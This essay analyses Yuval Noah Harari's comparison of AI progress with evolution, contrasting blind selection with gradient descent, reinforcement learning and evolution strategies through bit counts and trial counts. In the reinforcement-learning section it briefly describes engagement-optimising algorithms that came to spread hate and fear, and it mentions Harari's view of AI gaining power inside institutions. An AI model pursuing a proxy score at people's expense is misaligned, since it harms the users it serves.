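# Extrapolating AI progress decades ahead, and the comparison with biological evolution

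## The argument from evolution's slow pace to AI's future

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) decades ahead usually extrapolate the gains of recent years. A popular version adds a comparison with biological evolution. Life took billions of years to get from single cells to large animals, while AI went from labelling photographs to writing essays and computer programs within about a decade. People who make this argument conclude that a few more decades at this pace should carry AI far beyond human abilities and create grave risks.

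The historian Yuval Noah Harari, who wrote *Sapiens*, has made this comparison to large audiences since at least 2023. *'Sapiens' author says AI is an alien threat* (Taylor, 2023) reports that at the CogX Festival in London that September, he likened present AI to an amoeba that "could become a T. rex within 10 or 20 years". He said the same change took evolution hundreds of thousands of years, which is far too short, since single-celled life is more than three billion years older than the first dinosaurs. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with Gardels shortly before the American election of 2024, he spoke of billions of years for organisms and perhaps 20 for AI, and expected AI T. rexes in 2040 or 2050. His figure for evolution had grown several thousandfold while his figure for AI had barely changed, so he can hardly have worked out the second from the first.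 The 20 years presumably comes from his impression of how fast AI is moving now.

Harari kept using the comparison through 2025. In a talk early that year, as retold by the Russian magazine Собака.ru, he again likened ChatGPT to an amoeba and said reaching the T. rex stage might take a few decades. The Japan News' *Yuval Noah Harari Sees AI’s Rise Marking Historical Crossroads* (2025) gives the timing of the dinosaurs' arrival only as "someday". The full title of Big Think's May podcast episode, *Yuval Noah Harari* (2025), includes the phrase "amoeba of AI evolution".

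In 2026 he still talks about the same span of years but uses a different animal for comparison. A Romanian article, *Distrugerea omenirii de către AI va veni*, describes a conversation he recorded in August with Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. In it he speaks of the next five, ten or twenty years and compares people to cows, whose lives depend on markets they know nothing about. Business Today quotes the same comparison from another interview, in which he says that just as cows do not understand the finance that controls their lives, people will not understand the AI financial system that controls theirs "in 10 or 20 years". He also still refers to evolution. The transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026) shows that at Davos in January he compared four billion years of evolution with the last four years of AI, though his point was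 about lying and survival, not speed.

Ten or twenty years from 2023 is 2033 to 2043, and from 2026 it is 2036 to 2046. The two predictions concern different things, so the later dates don't mean the first prediction failed. But because both give the same span three years apart, "ten or twenty years" looks more like a way of saying "within your lifetime" than the result of a calculation.

### The argument in five premises

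Harari speaks to general audiences and does not set his reasoning out step by step. Written out, the argument behind the image runs:

1. AI has gained in years what evolution took vastly longer to produce.
2. So the process that makes AI produces capability far faster than evolution does.
3. That process will keep its recent pace for decades.
4. So AI will then stand to today's systems as a dinosaur stands to an amoeba.
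5. Systems like that carry grave risk, so the risk in the coming decades is high.

Premise 2 follows from premise 1 only if AI and evolution have been producing the same sort of thing, so that one can compare the amounts. Premise 3 is a separate factual claim that the first two don't support, since a process can be very fast and about to stop. It is also easy to miss, because in conversation people tend to express it only as an "if" clause. For example, Harari told The Economist in 2026 that AIs would take control in ten years. Antena 3's *Autorul „Sapiens” crede că AI va primi controlul sistemului financiar mondial* presented the forecast as holding if the current pace of development continues, and reported that he immediately added that the outcome is "not inevitable".

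Premise 5 needs more support than the comparison with a T. rex provides, because the danger from a more capable AI system depends on what it would do and what people would let it do. Harari thinks AI systems gain power by working inside existing banks, armies and governments, not through a robot uprising. He asked Gardels to imagine the best lawyer in the United States, who would be helpless if dropped in the savannah but who, inside the legal system, is more powerful than all the lions together. He also thinks that harm has already begun with "extremely primitive" systems, the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. If so, some of the risk does not depend on AI reaching the equivalent of a T. rex, and a person could reject premise 4 and still be worried.

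Harari also sees the speed of AI as a hazard in itself. In the London talk that Taylor reported, he said that people adapt well but need time, and that learning to live with industry took a century or more of failed experiments, including imperialism and Nazism. This concern depends on how fast AI develops compared with how quickly laws and institutions change, so the comparison with dinosaurs has no bearing on it.

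### How the two processes work, and what a trend is

Natural selection is the process by which inherited variants that leave more offspring become more common. New variants come from copying errors in genes and from the reshuffling of parents' genes, and they arise regardless of whether they would help. For example, a mutation that darkens a beetle's shell is no more likely on dark soil than on light soil. But birds overlook more of the dark beetles on dark soil, so those beetles leave more young, and after many generations most of the population is dark. This is a *blind search*, in which new variants appear without any information about which direction is better, but the better ones then spread.

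Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are large formulas with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers set these by gradient descent. For a language model such as the one behind ChatGPT, the training program shows the network some text, has it predict the next word, and scores how wrong the prediction was. It then computes how that error would change if each parameter rose slightly, and adjusts all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. This search for better parameters is *guided*, because every step uses information about what would improve the result.

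Developers often apply reinforcement learning after that first stage. It uses a reward signal, which is a score for the system's behaviour. For example, the system attempts a mathematics problem, a checker marks the answer, and training makes the kind of behaviour that scored well more likely. Nobody has to supply the method of solution. The attempts vary partly by chance, a little like mutation, but training then uses the score to direct the next change to the parameters. The score may reward something other than what people wanted. In his interview with Gardels, Harari gives the example of a social media company that set its algorithms to increase the time users spent on the site. The algorithms came to spread hate and fear because that kept people looking, though nobody had ordered it.

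Measuring AI's pace requires a capability measure, a number that represents what systems can do. The simplest is the share of questions a system gets right on a fixed test, but it cannot exceed 100%. Another is the *task time horizon*, the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A system has a one-hour horizon if it succeeds at half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour and at a smaller share of longer ones.

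No measure of this kind covers both amoebas and chatbots. ChatGPT can draft a contract, which no animal except humans can do, but it cannot find food or reproduce, as amoebas can. Whether it ranks above the amoeba, level with it or somewhere near the primates depends on which abilities are counted. The amoeba in Harari's remark therefore means only "very early", and premise 4 is just as vague, with no estimate of how far the AI of 2045 should exceed today's.

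An exponential trend is one in which a quantity grows by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Its *doubling time* is the time in which it doubles. If the quantity starts at $Q_0$ and has doubling time $D$, then after a time $t$ it stands at

$$Q(t) = Q_0 \cdot 2^{t/D}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a task time horizon starts at one hour and doubles every year. After ten years it is 1,024 hours, about half a year of full-time work. After twenty it is over a million hours, or some 500 working years. If the doubling time were two years instead, the horizon after twenty years would be only 1,024 hours. Premise 4 therefore depends almost entirely on how fast the doublings come and whether they continue, both of which are assumed in premise 3.

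### The search objection and the extrapolation objection

One criticism of the argument is that natural selection and machine learning are such different kinds of search that the speed of the first can't be used to predict the speed of the second. Natural selection works on random variation, and each trial takes an organism's lifetime. It favours whatever leaves more offspring, which doesn't require much intelligence, as amoebas show. Engineers choose a target, compute how to change every parameter to get closer to it, and can copy a finished system onto thousands of machines. They also train the system on text people have already written, so it starts from what human brains and cultures took a very long time to produce.

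A critic who takes this line can accept premises 1 and 2 in full. A guided search with a target would outrun a blind search without one whether AI stalled next year or improved for another century, so this difference in speed cannot help anyone predict which will happen. Similarly, animals took many millions of years to evolve wings, while engineers went from the first powered aeroplane in 1903 to supersonic flight in 1947. That contrast is accurate, but it gave no information about when speeds would stop rising. Anyone who had used it to forecast the speed of passenger travel would have been badly wrong, because airliners today fly no faster than those of the early 1960s.

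Not everyone accepts that the two searches are so different. In *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us*, Mounk and the writer Robert Wright discuss why training a large language model resembles evolution as much as it resembles learning. The resemblance may well be real, since both processes make many small changes, keep what works, and produce something no one designed part by part. But we can't infer from this that they improve at the same rate, let alone when either will run out of improvements to find.

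The other objection is to premise 3 and does not depend on the comparison with evolution. It holds that a few years of data cannot support a forecast for decades. In the talk that Собака.ru retold, Harari said the AI revolution was ten years old at most. The dates he gave Gardels, 2040 and 2050, were about 16 and 26 years ahead, so the forecast covered a period between one and a half and nearly three times as long as the record behind it. Very different curves can fit the same short record. An S-curve starts out nearly exponential and then levels off at a ceiling, and in its early years it can be impossible to tell from an exponential. Rising spending and better chips also contributed to the recent pace, and a forecaster who extends that pace assumes, usually without saying so, that its causes will continue as well.

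A defender of the argument can fairly answer part of this by saying that a short record justifies a wide range of dates, including early ones. Harari's own forecasts illustrate this. In Keio University X Dignity Center's *Special Talk Event with Prof. Yuval Noah Harari* (2025), he told a Tokyo audience that when he wrote *Homo Deus*, he thought AI able to surpass people might be hundreds of years away. Ten years later, developers were telling him that they could have human-level systems within five years, or even one. His earlier guess may well have been much too late. But an expectation that can shrink from centuries to years within a decade was never a firm basis for planning, and the new one rests on what the developers told him.

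The two objections are independent. Premise 3 could be true even if the comparison with evolution is worthless. If good measurements showed a steady doubling and its causes looked durable, a forecaster could extend the trend without considering biology. Equally, training might closely resemble natural selection, and the pace might still collapse because developers ran short of money or electricity. Refuting the comparison with evolution is therefore not evidence against the forecast itself. Refuting both halves of the argument would remove a reason to expect far more powerful AI by mid-century, but it wouldn't show that such AI won't come.

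### Three uses of evolution

Part of the trouble is that people appeal to evolution for different purposes and slide between them. Harari uses it as a yardstick of speed. He told Gardels that AI may need only 20 years "because digital evolution is far, far faster than organic evolution". This is the use that the search objection attacks. (His line at Keio University that AI advances "millions of times faster than biological advances" looks like another instance, but there he was explaining why AI worried him more than biotechnology did.)

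Evolution can also serve as proof that intelligence can be built. A process with no understanding or plan produced human brains from ordinary matter. So no law of nature forbids a physical system with human-level intelligence, and producing one does not require a designer who knows how thought works. Evolution's slowness does not weaken this argument, and its lack of understanding, if anything, strengthens it by suggesting that builders can succeed without much insight. But the proof is as compatible with human-level AI arriving in 2300 as in 2040, and it leaves open whether current methods are the right ones.

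The remaining use of the comparison is to estimate the computation required. A forecaster tries to add up all the neural activity in the evolution of animals, expresses it as a number of arithmetical operations, and treats the total as a guess at what a search for human-level intelligence might require. This figure is called an *evolution anchor*. Unlike Harari's comparison, it ignores calendar time. A billion years of small nervous systems could involve as many operations as an afternoon in a sufficiently enormous data centre. To get a date, the forecaster has to add a separate estimate of how quickly computation is becoming cheaper and how much of it anyone will pay for. The difference between blind and guided search affects this estimate too, but in a definite direction. If gradients and human designers save effort, the computation needed should be below the evolutionary total, perhaps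 far below it.

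## How natural selection and machine learning find improvements

If gradients save effort, we can calculate roughly how much, at least in simple cases, by comparing what natural selection and gradient-based learning each do in a single cycle.

### One generation of natural selection

Most mutations, which are copying errors in genes, have no effect or do harm, but a few help. Recombination, the reshuffling of parents' genes, can bring together two useful mutations that arose in different families. Selection then acts on the differences among the offspring.

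Suppose the dark beetles on dark soil leave 10% more young than the light ones, and young always have their parents' colour. The ratio of dark to light beetles then grows by a factor of 1.1 every generation. If 1% of the beetles are dark at the start, 99% are dark after about 96 generations. Selection has made the dark shell more common without improving the shell itself.

The speed of this process depends on how much the beetles differ in fitness, which is the number of offspring an organism can expect. *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change* (2012) describes the geneticist Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem, which says that natural selection raises average fitness at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. If a light beetle has a fitness of 1 and a dark one 1.1, the variance is 0.0025 when half the beetles are dark, and average fitness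 rises by about a quarter of one percent in that generation. When 99% are dark, it rises by about a hundredth of one percent, and selection can raise it almost no further until another useful mutation appears. Even a useful mutation can die out by bad luck, because it starts as a single copy. In the simplest models, a mutation with a 10% advantage has less than one chance in five of surviving its early generations.

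The word "blind" applies only to how variants arise, and it means that a mutation is no more likely to occur because it would help. Mutations still aren't all equally likely, since some stretches of DNA mutate more often than others, and radiation raises the rate. Selection isn't random. It favours dark beetles for as long as the soil stays dark, so evolution as a whole isn't pure chance.

*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses "blind" more broadly, for both natural selection and gradient descent, because they adjust inner parts until the outward behaviour is right, without understanding those parts. That is true, but gradient descent does have information about which way to adjust them.

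### One step of gradient descent

Write $\theta$ for the full list of a network's parameters and $L(\theta)$ for its loss, the error that training lowers. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. One step of gradient descent is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t),$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, is a small number that sets how far to move.

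A network with a single parameter $w$ can illustrate gradient descent. Suppose it predicts $y$ by multiplying $x$ by $w$, $w$ is currently 1, and the training example is $x = 2$, $y = 6$. The prediction is 2, and the squared error is 16. The slope of that error with respect to $w$ is $2 \times (2-6) \times 2 = -16$, so the program can determine that raising $w$ would lower the error without testing higher and lower values. With a learning rate of 0.05, the new $w$ is $1 + 0.8 = 1.8$, the prediction becomes 3.6, and the error falls to 5.76.

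Training a language model repeats the same step for each batch of text, changing billions of parameters at once. The loss is large when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next.

The gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of the current parameters, so it cannot be used to find a much better arrangement far away. Engineers decide how many layers a network has and how they connect, and ordinary gradient descent adjusts the parameters within that structure without adding new parts. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* grants that natural selection has an advantage here, because mutations can change how genes build an organism. For example, a copying error can duplicate an entire gene, and the spare copy can then evolve a new function.

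### One update from a scored attempt

Reinforcement learning starts from an attempt and a score. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, which the AI company published in 2025, describes a typical set-up for mathematics. The researchers gave a language model about 10,000 problems and had it attempt each one 32 times, with some randomness in its choice of words. A checker marked each answer right or wrong. For each attempt they took the reward and subtracted the average reward of the 32 attempts at the same problem. In its simplest form, leaving out a correction they applied for differences between the program that generates attempts and the one that trains, the update is

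$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta \sum_i (r_i - \bar{r}) \, \nabla \log p_\theta(a_i),$$

where $a_i$ is an attempt, $r_i$ its reward, $\bar{r}$ the average reward and $p_\theta(a_i)$ the probability that the model gives to producing that attempt.

Suppose 8 of the 32 attempts are correct. The average reward is then 0.25, so each correct attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The update makes every word of the correct attempts more likely and every word of the wrong ones less likely, including any good steps they contain. If all 32 attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

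This method works partly by trial and error. Its gradient shows how to make a given attempt more or less likely, but not whether the attempt was good or how to improve it. The method relies on chance variation to produce better attempts and on the score to identify them, much as natural selection relies on mutation and survival.

### What a random step is worth

We can estimate how much it helps to know which direction to move by comparing a gradient step with a random step of the same length in a network with $d$ parameters. We assume both steps are short enough that the loss changes in proportion to the distance moved along the gradient.

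A random direction in a space with many dimensions is almost perpendicular to any particular direction. Its component along the best direction is as likely to be negative as positive, so it averages zero, and its typical size is $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. With a million parameters, a typical random step therefore helps or hurts about a thousandth as much as a gradient step of the same length helps.

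Now keep the step if it helps and undo it if it hurts. Half of the trials are wasted. For large $d$, the component follows a bell curve, and averaging its positive half over all trials gives

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \approx \frac{0.4}{\sqrt{d}}$$

of a gradient step per trial. For $d = 1{,}000{,}000$ this is 0.0004, so it takes about 2,500 trials to gain what one gradient step gains. With 100 parameters it takes about 25. Thinking Machines Lab puts the largest language models at more than a trillion parameters, for which the same formula gives 2.5 million.

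These figures count trials, and a trial takes less computation than a gradient step. Training programs compute gradients by backpropagation, which works backwards from the error through the layers of the network. This takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as running the network forwards. A gradient step needs both passes, so it takes about as much computation as three trials. In the million-parameter example, that reduces the saving from a factor of 2,500 to about 830. Backpropagation also needs a formula for the loss with usable slopes. Random search needs only a way to tell better from worse, so it can also use a customer's opinion or the outcome of a court case, which nobody can differentiate.

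Large populations also change the calculation, though picking the single best of many mutants helps surprisingly little. With a million parameters, the best of 1,000 random steps gains about 0.3% as much as a gradient step, and the best of a million gains about 0.5%. But a population runs its trials at the same time, so the number of trials may be a poor guide to how long a search takes. A teaspoon of soil can contain hundreds of millions of bacteria, whose mutations are all tested during the same few hours. Recombination makes better use of a population than picking the best mutant, because it can combine improvements that arose in different individuals.

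Curvature usually slows random search further. Suppose the loss forms a perfectly round bowl in $d$ dimensions and the network is at distance $r$ from the bottom. A gradient step of the right length goes straight to the bottom. Random steps go almost entirely sideways, which in a bowl means climbing, so they only succeed if they are very short. The best length is about $1.2\,r/\sqrt{d}$. At that length, about 27% of trials succeed, and the average trial shortens the distance by only $0.2\,r/d$. For a network with a million parameters, halving the distance takes about 3.4 million trials. With curvature, the handicap grows with $d$ instead of $\sqrt{d}$.

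Unlike round bowls, real loss surfaces have long, narrow valleys, in which gradient descent zigzags between the walls and may need thousands of steps. They also have many directions in which the loss hardly changes, which helps the random search a great deal. If only $k$ of the $d$ directions affect the loss, random movement in the rest does no harm, and $k$ replaces $d$ in the calculation. A network's parameter count alone therefore doesn't determine the advantage of gradients. The same caution applies to the length of a genome, because many of its letters have little or no effect on the organism.

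### Information per generation, attempt and word

Another way to compare the searches is by how much information each trial supplies, measured in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. For natural selection, the simplest calculation counts deaths. *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives the example of two parents with 16 children, of whom on average two survive to reproduce. Cutting 16 down to two means halving three times, so selection supplies three bits per generation.

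The neuroscientist Robert Worden reached a similar limit in 1995 and later defended it. In *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022), he counts only information that shows up in the organism's body or behaviour. For example, a species that goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to entirely blue-eyed has gained one bit. He argues that if couples have $N$ children on average, the long-term gain is below about $\log_2(N/2)$ bits per generation. With four children per couple, the limit is about one bit per generation for all traits combined, including eyes, immune systems and brains.

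The physicist David MacKay disagreed in 1999. He used a deliberately crude model in which a genome consists of $G$ positions, each either good or bad, and an organism's fitness is the number of good ones. Every generation the population doubles, and the less fit half dies without reproducing. In the abstract that Worden reproduces, MacKay reports that a population gains up to about one bit per generation through mutation alone, but can gain on the order of $\sqrt{G}$ bits per generation with recombination.

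The square root comes from the spread in the population. If each position is good or bad at random, the number of good positions averages $G/2$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{G}/2$. The fitter half of a bell curve averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. For a genome with $G = 10^8$, the standard deviation is 5,000, so the first round of selection raises the average by about 4,000 good positions. Without sex, the survivors' offspring would be near-copies of their parents, and the population would soon run out of differences to select from. Recombination restores the spread by mixing good and bad positions from different parents, so the next round can also make a large gain.

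Worden calls the additive assumption absurd. A protein works only if it folds properly, which depends on how its building blocks combine. A chain of chemical reactions stops if one enzyme fails, however good the rest are. In such cases fitness behaves more like a product than a sum, because one failed part can reduce it to zero. He also objects that MacKay's count of "good" positions measures nothing a biologist could observe. Worden is defending his own result, and he concedes that his 1995 proof was not rigorous. But his objection to additivity is serious for complex organs, whose parts have to fit together. Otto and Lenormand (2002) raise a related doubt, reporting that theoretical models often favour frequent sex and recombination only under quite restrictive conditions. Reshuffling can break up good combinations as well as create them. They add that many of these models assumed infinite,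 isolated populations, which may have hidden some of the benefits. A more recent article, *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory*, still cites MacKay's result as showing that recombination speeds up the gain of information, though the citation itself does not test that result.

A proof from 2022 does not need the additive assumption. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, measure information by how far selection shifts the probabilities of a population's possible states away from what chance alone would produce. They prove that the gain per generation cannot exceed

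$$k \, N \, C,$$

where $N$ is the population size and $C$ measures how much fitness varies within the population. The factor $k$ is 1 for asexual species and 2 for sexual ones in which selection acts on both parents. When selection is weak, $C$ is roughly the variance in relative fitness divided by 1.4. For a sexual population of 10,000 with a variance of 0.01, the limit comes to about 144 bits per generation.

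This also helps explain the older limits. Selection strong enough to make the outcome certain within one generation gains only one bit per unit of $C$, while very weak selection can gain up to $N$ bits. Hledík and colleagues say that Worden, and the geneticist Motoo Kimura before him, found such strict limits because their models left out chance. Weak selection can act on many genes at once, and the information adds up. In one simulation of 40 individuals with 1,000 freely recombining gene positions, selection maintained about 0.09 bits at each position, but 88 bits altogether. However, $kNC$ is a ceiling, and a real population may fall far below it, partly because much of its selection goes into removing new harmful mutations. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* says that natural selection could gain only a handful of bits per generation in our ancestors. That may be right,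 but it is not settled, because the limit depends on how one models genes and defines information.

The differences between machine learning methods are larger. The philosopher Toby Ord calculated them in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), where "RL" stands for reinforcement learning. Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-4 has about 100,000 different tokens, so naming one takes about 16 bits, which is the most a model could learn from seeing the next token. If the model already knows how common each token is, the figure falls to about 11 bits. A model well into its training on text can predict most of what comes next, and Ord estimates that each token then offers about three bits.

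A pass or fail mark provides at most one bit of information, at the end of an attempt. Ord took 10,000 tokens as a reasonable length for the long reasoning tasks of early 2025, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For programming tasks that take a person an hour or more, he guessed a million tokens per attempt, or about a millionth of a bit per token, compared with three bits per token from ordinary text. The mark provides a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds in one attempt out of a hundred, the mark provides an average of only 0.08 bits, because failure was already almost certain.

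Thinking Machines Lab made much the same argument and tested one of its consequences. If reinforcement learning supplies very little information, a small number of parameters should have room for all of it. The researchers used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. They trained on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, and the mark for each attempt supplied at most one bit, for a maximum of 320,000 bits. The smallest version of LoRA added about 3 million parameters to a model with 8 billion, and it learned mathematics as well as training all 8 billion did. When they trained on example text instead, small additions ran out of room and fell behind. These results fit the low count of bits, but they don't measure how many the model absorbed. The researchers also calculated that the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero,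 a Chinese reasoning model, used 5.3 million attempts and so supplied at most 5.3 million bits. They predicted that LoRA could reproduce that result too.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, accepts that reinforcement learning provides few bits but argues that those bits are more useful. It says that most of what a model learns from predicting text is irrelevant to solving a given problem, whereas a pass mark directly concerns whether the model solved it. Training a model to predict its own successful attempts, token by token, provides far more bits than the marks do, yet reportedly improves the model less. The essay presents this as a puzzle that a simple count of bits can't explain, but gives no data for it. It also overstates its case by calling the single bit "all signal", since it mentions elsewhere that attempts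 often fail for trivial reasons, such as missing formatting.

Ord had already acknowledged that some bits matter more than others. He points out that much text on the internet, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, has little value. He guessed that reinforcement learning produces deep but narrow skills. For example, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained programs that far surpassed people at Go, but a program trained that way couldn't play noughts and crosses. The 2026 essay takes a compatible view, arguing that a few bits are enough when a model is already close to solving the task but could never teach a model language from scratch. Reinforcement learning on language models therefore depends on the enormous amount of information the models first absorb from text.

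By MacKay's estimate, natural selection can gain on the order of 10,000 bits of information per generation in a genome of $10^8$ positions. In a population of 100,000, that is about a tenth of a bit per organism, which is comparable to what a pass or fail mark supplies per attempt. If Worden is right, the figure for evolution is far lower. Predicting text supplies far more information than either. Ord estimates that GPT-4 trained on about $10^{13}$ tokens at three bits each, or $3 \times 10^{13}$ bits in total. The human genome can hold at most $6 \times 10^9$ bits, about one five-thousandth as much, though it specifies how to grow a brain that learns, not what that brain will end up knowing.

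### Searches that are partly blind and partly guided

Many methods fall between natural selection and gradient descent. A mathematical result links the two directly. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, studied the simplest form of neuroevolution, in which a program trains a neural network by mutation. The program adds a small random number to every parameter, keeps the change if the loss doesn't rise, and otherwise undoes it. The researchers proved that, as the mutations become very small, the average path of many such runs obeys

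$$\frac{d\langle\theta\rangle}{dt} = -\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \, \frac{\nabla L}{|\nabla L|},$$

where $\sigma$ is the typical change to each parameter and $t$ counts trials. This is gradient descent with steps of a fixed length, even though the program never computes a gradient. A mutation changes all $d$ parameters and so has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. Dividing the average progress by that length gives $0.4/\sqrt{d}$, the same figure as before.

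Tests on small networks supported the result. One network had 90 parameters and learned to reproduce a sine wave. At the mutation size used, each trial moved about 2.4 times as far as a gradient step but on average made only a tenth as much progress. The average of 1,000 runs closely followed the path of gradient descent. The same was true of a deeper network with 7,489 parameters, averaged over 100 runs. Under another rule, which sometimes accepts a harmful mutation, the average approximated ordinary gradient descent, but the individual runs bore little resemblance to it.

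The theorem shows that random mutation plus selection can follow a gradient without computing it, which gives limited support to the view that evolution and machine learning are alike. Whitelam and colleagues proved that the average paths agree, not that the two methods are equally efficient. In a single run with a million parameters and a constant slope, the accumulated sideways movement exceeds the forward progress for about the first three million trials. The proof also covers only single networks with very small mutations, without a population or recombination, so it applies to only a small part of what happens in nature.

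Evolution strategies use random trials more efficiently. The program makes many copies of a network, adds different random changes to each, and scores them all. It then averages the changes, each weighted by its score. The parts of the changes perpendicular to the gradient tend to cancel, while the parts along it add up, so the average estimates the gradient. With $n$ copies and $d$ parameters, and ignoring curvature and noise in the scores, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about $\sqrt{n/(n+d)}$, where 1 is perfect agreement. For a million parameters, 1,000 copies give about 0.03, ten times the value from picking the best copy, and a million copies give about 0.7.

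Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI made this approach popular in 2017, in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*. The copies hardly need to communicate, so the work is easy to spread over many machines. With 1,440 processor cores, the team taught a simulated human figure to walk in about ten minutes. Their method matched a standard reinforcement-learning method on most Atari games but used three to ten times as much data.

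*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Xin Qiu and colleagues, 2025) applied evolution strategies to existing language models with billions of parameters, a scale at which few researchers had expected the method to work. It used only about 30 altered copies per step and reported better results than reinforcement learning on a number puzzle. By the formula above, 30 copies should give an almost useless estimate for a billion parameters. The likely explanation is that a model already trained on text needs to change in only a few directions, so the number that matters in the formula is far smaller than a billion. This would also fit the success of the smallest LoRA. The result does not suggest that 30 random copies per step would be enough to train a language model from scratch.

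AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses an evolutionary cycle to search for better computer programs. A language model reads some of the best programs found so far and proposes changes, another program runs and scores the results, and the good ones go into a collection from which the language model gets its next examples. The language model has learned from a huge amount of human code which changes tend to be sensible, so its proposals are not blind as mutations are. It can also change the structure of a program, which gradient descent cannot do. Among other discoveries, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs when applied twice. DeepMind also tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics and reported that it matched the best known solution in about 75%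 of cases and improved on it in about 20%. A computer could automatically score solutions to all of these problems, and AlphaEvolve needs such scores to select among the changes it proposes.

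## Whether the pace of evolution says anything about the pace of AI

Anyone who claims that AI is developing faster than life did needs a unit of comparison. Harari uses calendar years, but generations, trials, computation or information would be just as defensible, and they give very different answers.

### The dates behind the amoeba and the dinosaur

In the talk that Taylor reported, Harari compared hundreds of thousands of years for evolution with 10 or 20 for AI. Those figures would make AI somewhere between 10,000 and 90,000 times as fast.

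Fossils make the ratio far larger. The oldest widely accepted traces of life date from about 3.5 billion years ago, and *T. rex* appeared about 68 million years ago. But an amoeba is not an early form of life. Its cell has a nucleus, as ours do, and the oldest clear fossils of such cells are about 1.65 billion years old. Amoebas that built small vase-shaped shells left fossils from about 750 million years ago. (Strictly, no amoeba ever became a dinosaur, since the two are very distant cousins.) The speed-up depends on where the clock starts:

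| Starting point | Years until *T. rex* | Speed-up if AI takes 20 years | Speed-up if AI takes 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest accepted traces of life | 3.4 billion | 170 million | 340 million |
| Oldest clear fossils of cells with a nucleus | 1.6 billion | 80 million | 160 million |
| Oldest fossils of shell-building amoebas | 680 million | 34 million | 68 million |

Harari later gave Gardels a figure of billions of years, which is roughly in this range. His phrase from the Tokyo event, "millions of times faster", would be an underestimate.

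However, none of these ratios measures how fast AI has progressed. They compare the 3.4 billion years that evolution took with the 10 or 20 years that Harari forecasts for AI, which haven't happened yet. Because the resulting speed is calculated from his forecast, it can't be evidence for it. Premise 1 is about what AI has already gained, so to test it we need to compare something that both evolution and AI have finished.

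It is also unclear which AI system should count as the amoeba, and biology gives no reason to prefer one over another. Harari chose the AI of 2023, and in May 2025 Big Think still had him calling ChatGPT the amoeba, though OpenAI had changed the model behind it several times by then. If the amoeba is ChatGPT as released in November 2022, the *T. rex* should arrive between 2032 and 2042. If it is AlexNet, the 2012 network that made neural networks the standard way to label photographs, the *T. rex* should arrive between 2022 and 2032. If it is the perceptron, a simple network that Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated in 1958, the *T. rex* should have arrived between 1968 and 1978.

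The comparison also doesn't show how AI would get from one organism to the other. Animals appeared roughly 600 million years ago, so if AI followed evolution's timetable, compressed from 3.4 billion years into 20, it would remain microbial for about 17 years and go from sponge to *T. rex* in the last three. Harari presumably doesn't expect that, but the comparison implies it if taken literally.

### Generations, trials, information and computation

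Comparing evolution and AI in calendar years makes the process with the shorter cycle look faster, so a biologist might prefer to count generations. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees some six or seven million years ago, or about 260,000 generations at 25 years each. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on 300 billion tokens in batches of 3.2 million, or about 94,000 updates. If one update corresponds to one generation, GPT-3 needed about a third as many cycles to learn to write passable English as our ancestors needed to evolve from apes into people. Counting cycles instead of years therefore reduces AI's speed advantage from a factor of tens of millions to about three. A sceptic could object that an update isn't much like a generation, but the comparison in years has a similar weakness.

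Evolution is the faster process if we count trials per year, which reverses the result. William Whitman and colleagues estimated in 1998 that bacteria and similar microbes produce about $1.7 \times 10^{30}$ new cells a year, each a trial for natural selection. Ord estimates that GPT-4 trained on about $10^{13}$ tokens, with one scored prediction per token. If training took three months, that is a rate of $4 \times 10^{13}$ trials a year. Evolution therefore runs about 40 quadrillion times as many trials a year as GPT-4's training did, though it gains very little from each one.

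AI is also far ahead when progress is measured in information. The human genome holds at most $6 \times 10^9$ bits, which averages fewer than two bits a year over 3.5 billion years of evolution. GPT-4 was trained on $3 \times 10^{13}$ bits of text in three months, a rate about 70 trillion times higher. But the genome figure is an upper limit on the information one species still carries, while the text figure includes everything in the training data, whether or not the model retained it.

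All the nervous systems in the history of animals have together performed vastly more operations than any AI training run. This is a reason to think that people can afford to build AI systems, but it doesn't show how quickly those systems will improve.

These answers range from a factor of three to a factor of trillions, and one is in the opposite direction. Each is correct for the quantity it measures, but none measures capability, the subject of premise 2.

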